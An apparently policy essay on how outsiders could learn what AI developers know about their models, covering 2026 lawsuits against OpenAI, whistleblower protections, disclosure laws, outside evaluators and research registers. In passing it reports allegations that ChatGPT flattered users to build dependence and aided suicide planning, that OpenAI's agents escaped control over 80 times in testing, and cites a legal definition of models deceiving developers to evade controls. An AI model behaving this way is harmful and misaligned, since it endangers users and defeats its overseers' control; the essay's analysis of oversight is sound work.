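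The best test would resemble Erick Turner's comparison of antidepressant trials. Someone would need a complete list of a developer's studies of its users, made before the results were known, to check which ones the company published. If the developer published unwelcome results about as often as welcome ones, the tobacco comparison would not apply to that company, even if it published few of either.

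The kinds of research a developer stops publishing can also suggest why it stopped. Fear of rivals is the more likely cause if the developer has become equally reluctant to publish everything, including flattering work on its models' abilities, whereas fear of liability is more likely if it still publishes papers on training methods but no longer publishes papers on users. Strauss and colleagues' data show that publication at Google DeepMind declined, but not whether publication of unfavourable results declined faster.

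Internal files could also show that the prediction is too generous. If a court or a leak revealed that a developer had evidence of a coming catastrophe and told the public something more comforting, the distinction drawn here between harm to users and harm to everyone would be wrong. Anthropic's redactions are a smaller test. The company's explanation was honest if the missing passages hold only measurements and methods a competitor could use. But if they show that its researchers expected AI to speed up their work much faster than METR was able to say, the redactions hid the size of the danger from the public.

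## How outsiders could learn what AI developers know

Two sets of documents would settle most of the argument over AI developers. One is a complete list of the studies each company has run on its users, with the results. The other is the evidence about unreleased models and the speed of AI research, including the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Lawsuits, whistleblowers, reporting laws and outside evaluators each provide access to part of this material.

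### What the 2026 lawsuits could reach

When Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, the company already faced more than 20 lawsuits (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT has helped people plan suicide and violence and has given dangerous medical advice, and that some models flatter users and imitate emotion because OpenAI wanted to make people dependent on them.

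These October suits could uncover the research that AI developers have most reason to withhold. To prove that OpenAI cultivated dependence, the states will want its experiments on flattery, on how long people keep talking and on how they feel afterwards. So far they have little of this research and rely on whistleblowers, OpenAI's public claims and its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. In the earlier suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleaded everything else "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not confirmed. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all concern an older product, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking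 agents'* (2026).

California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from dangerous models, ran them in a test environment with known weaknesses, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is little indication of how serious these incidents were, and OpenAI had said in October that its review had found nothing close to the July break-in.

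California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the accusation without a reply from OpenAI. In June, the company had told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating with a separate group of attorneys general.

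In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is a good guide to what a state can demand before it sues. Its sixteen requests include one for the name of every employee, officer or agent who has ever raised a concern about the safety of any model test, and one for all documents about those concerns. OpenAI must hand over every draft of a document as well as the final version. If it has destroyed a document, it must say who did so, when and why. It must also list each privileged document with its author, recipients and subject.

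The demand for drafts could matter a great deal. Researchers needed both the January 1998 plan and later versions to discover that Philip Morris had changed the analysis of its cigarette additives. But Alabama asked about tests and break-ins, so even a full answer would omit most research on ordinary users. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that no request mentions Alabama's residents, which gives OpenAI an argument that the state has overreached.

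Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November to try to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. This suit covers the most developers but may produce the fewest documents. The groups' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of building something they openly call dangerous, whereas tobacco companies were accused of hiding the dangers of their products. The evidence includes interviews with executives, a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's securities filing. Because the groups rely on public warnings, they have less need for internal ones. A judge could also dismiss the case before discovery, because this California law requires private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, to show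 that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

Lawsuits are slow. Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies three years and nine months after it sued. State attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, and the case reached trial in August 2026. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would come to trial in 2029 or 2030, when the models concerned will be several generations old. Filings before trial could reveal some documents earlier, as the Project Mercury filing did.

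### How the files could stay sealed

Courts can usually make a company show its trade secrets to the other side in a lawsuit under a protective order. But California's evidence code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. An AI developer can claim that its internal research is a trade secret more plausibly than a cigarette company could, because a study of how to make a chatbot less flattering may also describe how the company trains it.

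California's court rules presume that the public may see what the parties file when they ask a judge to decide the merits of a case. The presumption does not cover papers filed in discovery disputes. So a study of ChatGPT's users would most likely become public if a lawyer used it at trial or in a motion that could decide part of the case.

A settlement can end the case before that happens. Character.AI has already settled, and news reports of Meta's August deal with the states mention no duty to publish documents. *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, April 2026) recommended paying the state's outside lawyers a contingent fee, which is normally a share of what they recover. Lawyers paid this way earn more from a larger settlement but nothing from an archive of documents. Minnesota's lawyers worked on the same terms, though, and the tobacco archive exists because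 that state's attorney general insisted on it. Any of the nine attorneys general suing OpenAI over its chatbot could insist on an archive too. Nine courts will also decide separately what to seal, which improves the chance that some documents become public.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can disclose a study long before a court gets to it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law written for AI developers' staff. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. As enacted in September 2025, the protection has several limits:

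- It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
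- The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

That list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI did dismiss Tomek Korbak over how he communicated with METR, SB 53 does not clearly protect that communication. It also would not protect a researcher who found that long conversations made lonely people lonelier. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but making people lonelier may not be.

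Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the commission's rules forbid agreements that impede such reports. An Anthropic employee who thought the company's S-1 misled investors about a known danger could report it under these protections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a broader range of reports about AI dangers and would stop companies from making workers waive that protection.

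Confidentiality agreements matter most when someone wants to tell the public. Under a 2016 federal law, people cannot be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the same document to a newspaper. Merrell Williams, who copied the Brown and Williamson papers, had promised to keep them confidential, so this law would not have protected the most useful leak in the tobacco record. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

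In a letter on 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general demanded that nobody at OpenAI be punished for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama's request for names, seventeen days later, could help or hurt the same people. Investigators would learn whom to question, but OpenAI would have to compile the list, and an employee who complained in confidence might not want to be on it.

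Whistleblowers are limited mainly because each one sees only part of a company's research. Someone who leaks an alarming study of users can't show how many reassuring studies the company also left unpublished.

### What developers must report

Three laws now require the largest developers to disclose some of what they find. The requirements cover catastrophic risks much better than harm to ordinary users.

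| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Similar to California's | A summary where needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
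| What officials get | Summaries of risks from models used internally, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | A full report on each model before release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Must a bad result appear? | Yes, if it comes from an assessment made under the company's own framework | Broadly as in California | Yes, if it bears on a systemic risk the company has to assess |

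SB 53 does not let a developer leave out a catastrophic risk assessment because the results were bad. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But each company writes its own framework, so it has a lot of influence over which studies count as assessments. A summary can also be vague without being false. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size.

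A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report many of the 80 losses of control it admitted to California. The state's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, does not have to release them under public records law, but it will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

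The EU gets more detail than California but publishes less. Under the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the act, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that includes its test results and random samples of what the model produced. An official could use the samples to notice that a summary made the results look better than they were, which nobody can do with California's summaries alone. The Commission can also demand further documents and test models itself. Outsiders see little of this because officials must protect trade secrets.

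The act also exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Developers can argue that this covers systems they use only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. California's required quarterly summaries are therefore more useful for unreleased models, though the public doesn't see them.

None of the three laws plainly requires a company to disclose an experiment showing that its chatbot makes some people dependent. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", but it is aimed at large-scale manipulation. California's separate law on companion chatbots requires operators to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. It does not require them to disclose studies of whether the conversations contributed to the crises.

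Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, at the federal level, developers have begun to adopt President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework. Because developers regulate themselves under this framework, they still decide what information to withhold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have been much faster than courts. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its staff finished work there. METR's staff had also seen material that lawyers in a lawsuit over user safety would probably never request, such as estimates of how fast the company's research was improving.

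As METR's work at Anthropic showed, the AI developer makes the final decision on what outside evaluators examine and publish, and they depend on it to invite them back. These reviews would be more informative if evaluators had the right to publish their overall conclusions without the developer's approval and a third party ruled on disputed redactions. Public companies already accept similar terms for their accounts. They pay their auditors but have to publish the auditor's opinion. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of the largest AI developers. SB 53, which replaced it, only requires a company to disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

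Evaluators are currently the best source on catastrophic risk, but they provide little information about harm to users. METR studies what models can do and whether those models are under control. Nobody has published a similar review of user research, which would require reading the product teams' experiments. Companies may resist such a review more strongly than they resist current evaluations, because plaintiffs could use it in pending lawsuits.

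### How disclosure duties can reduce research

A company can avoid disclosing a bad result by not running the study. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, modelled this choice in a paper first circulated in 2006. In a simplified example, half of all products are safe and half are risky, and even the maker can't tell which without a $5 test. Buyers will pay $100 for a product they know is safe, $60 for one they know is risky and $80 if they don't know.

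1. Suppose the law requires makers to publish any test result. A maker that tests gets $100 half the time and $60 half the time. The average is $80, or $75 after paying for the test. A maker that doesn't test gets $80, so nobody tests.
2. Suppose makers may keep quiet instead, and buyers do not yet suspect anything. A maker that tests can publish a good result and sell for $100, or hide a bad one and sell for $80. The average is $90, or $85 after the test, so testing pays.
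3. Buyers eventually realise that silent makers have probably had bad results, and the price of an unlabelled product falls to $60. Testing still pays, because a maker that tests averages $75 and one that doesn't gets $60.

Companies have done no research under the compulsory rule and have tested every product under the voluntary one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that compulsory disclosure is better for information companies already have, but that voluntary disclosure can be better overall because companies learn more. The two rules have the same result if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, even when they were not careless, because buyers' ignorance no longer saves them money.

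The third step depends on buyers being suspicious of products whose makers publish no results. If they aren't, those products keep selling for $80 and the bad results stay in the files. This is closer to what happened with cigarettes, so voluntary disclosure can leave plenty of research that helps nobody until a court or a leak exposes it. Lawsuits also change companies' incentives, because plaintiffs look for bad results and have no reason to publicise good ones. A company's lawyers may object more to a study that might be used in court than to one the law would require the company to publish whatever the result.

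The model leaves out other reasons for doing research. AI developers have to test their models to make them work, and customers wouldn't trust a coding agent that nobody had tried to break. These reasons protect research on reliability and dangerous abilities better than research on users' welfare. A company must know whether people come back to its chatbot, but it can make a profit without knowing whether they are better off.

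### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

The closest thing to a test of the model is what happened at Meta after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked its internal research in 2021. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had told Congress that Meta changed its research rules about six weeks after the first stories about the leak. They said the new rules covered sensitive subjects such as children, politics and harassment, and suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the work, or describe their findings less precisely. Meta said the employees had combined a few examples to fit a story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division alone since early 2022.

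Both accounts could be accurate, but together they only partly fit the model. Meta doesn't seem to have stopped studying its users. There is stronger evidence that it changed how researchers wrote up their work and who saw it first, which also fits the advice that the District of Columbia's lawyers found in documents from 2022 and 2023. Meta laid off thousands of people in those years, so layoffs could explain even a clear fall in research. Project Mercury isn't evidence of the leaks' effect, because Meta ran it in 2020, before they happened.

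### Testing rules, registers and archives

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the problem arises because companies can choose not to test, and required testing removes that choice. A drug company can't avoid bad results by skipping trials, because the FDA won't approve an untested drug. A regulator could similarly require a developer with many users to give a new companion feature to a random group first, then compare loneliness and dependence in that group with a group that doesn't have the feature. But officials may choose tests that miss the real danger, and companies may then run only those tests. The law should require testing as well as reporting, because DuPont's legal duty to report risks did not require it to investigate how its chemicals had spread.

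A register would make missing studies visible. Companies would list each study before knowing the result, as American law has required for most drug trials since 2007. In 2022, Erick Turner and colleagues examined trials of four newer antidepressants and found that journals had published about half of the unfavourable ones as unfavourable, compared with three of 36 in their earlier study. Only 15 of the new trials were unfavourable and much else had changed in medicine, so the improvement can't all be credited to registers. A register of AI studies would need a threshold for which studies to list, because developers run thousands of small experiments and can't describe each one in advance.

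Companies could also pay for research they do not control. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with money from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and neither decides what it publishes. The Council for Tobacco Research appeared similar, but company lawyers handled some of its projects. A similar institute for chatbots would need access to usage records, which only the developers have, and would need to protect users' privacy.

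An independent archive would suit AI better than most industries, because AI trade secrets lose their value quickly. Developers could deposit their safety research with an outside custodian, which would publish an index immediately and the papers after, say, five years. SB 53 already requires companies to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of documents they redact, but the companies hold those copies themselves. An archive would include studies that no one had requested in a lawsuit. However, researchers who know that outsiders will read their reports may write less down. British American Tobacco's scientists learned to choose their words with a hostile reader in mind.

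Lawmakers could reduce that fear by limiting the use of deposited studies as evidence against the company that ran them. US hospitals already have such protection for some reports of medical errors. This protection might have persuaded Philip Morris to let Victor DeNoble publish, since his managers told him they were closing his laboratory because of litigation. But it would also have kept smokers like Rose Cipollone from using his results in court, and they needed those results to win. A compromise would protect only the studies that a company publishes promptly, so plaintiffs could still use any it hid.
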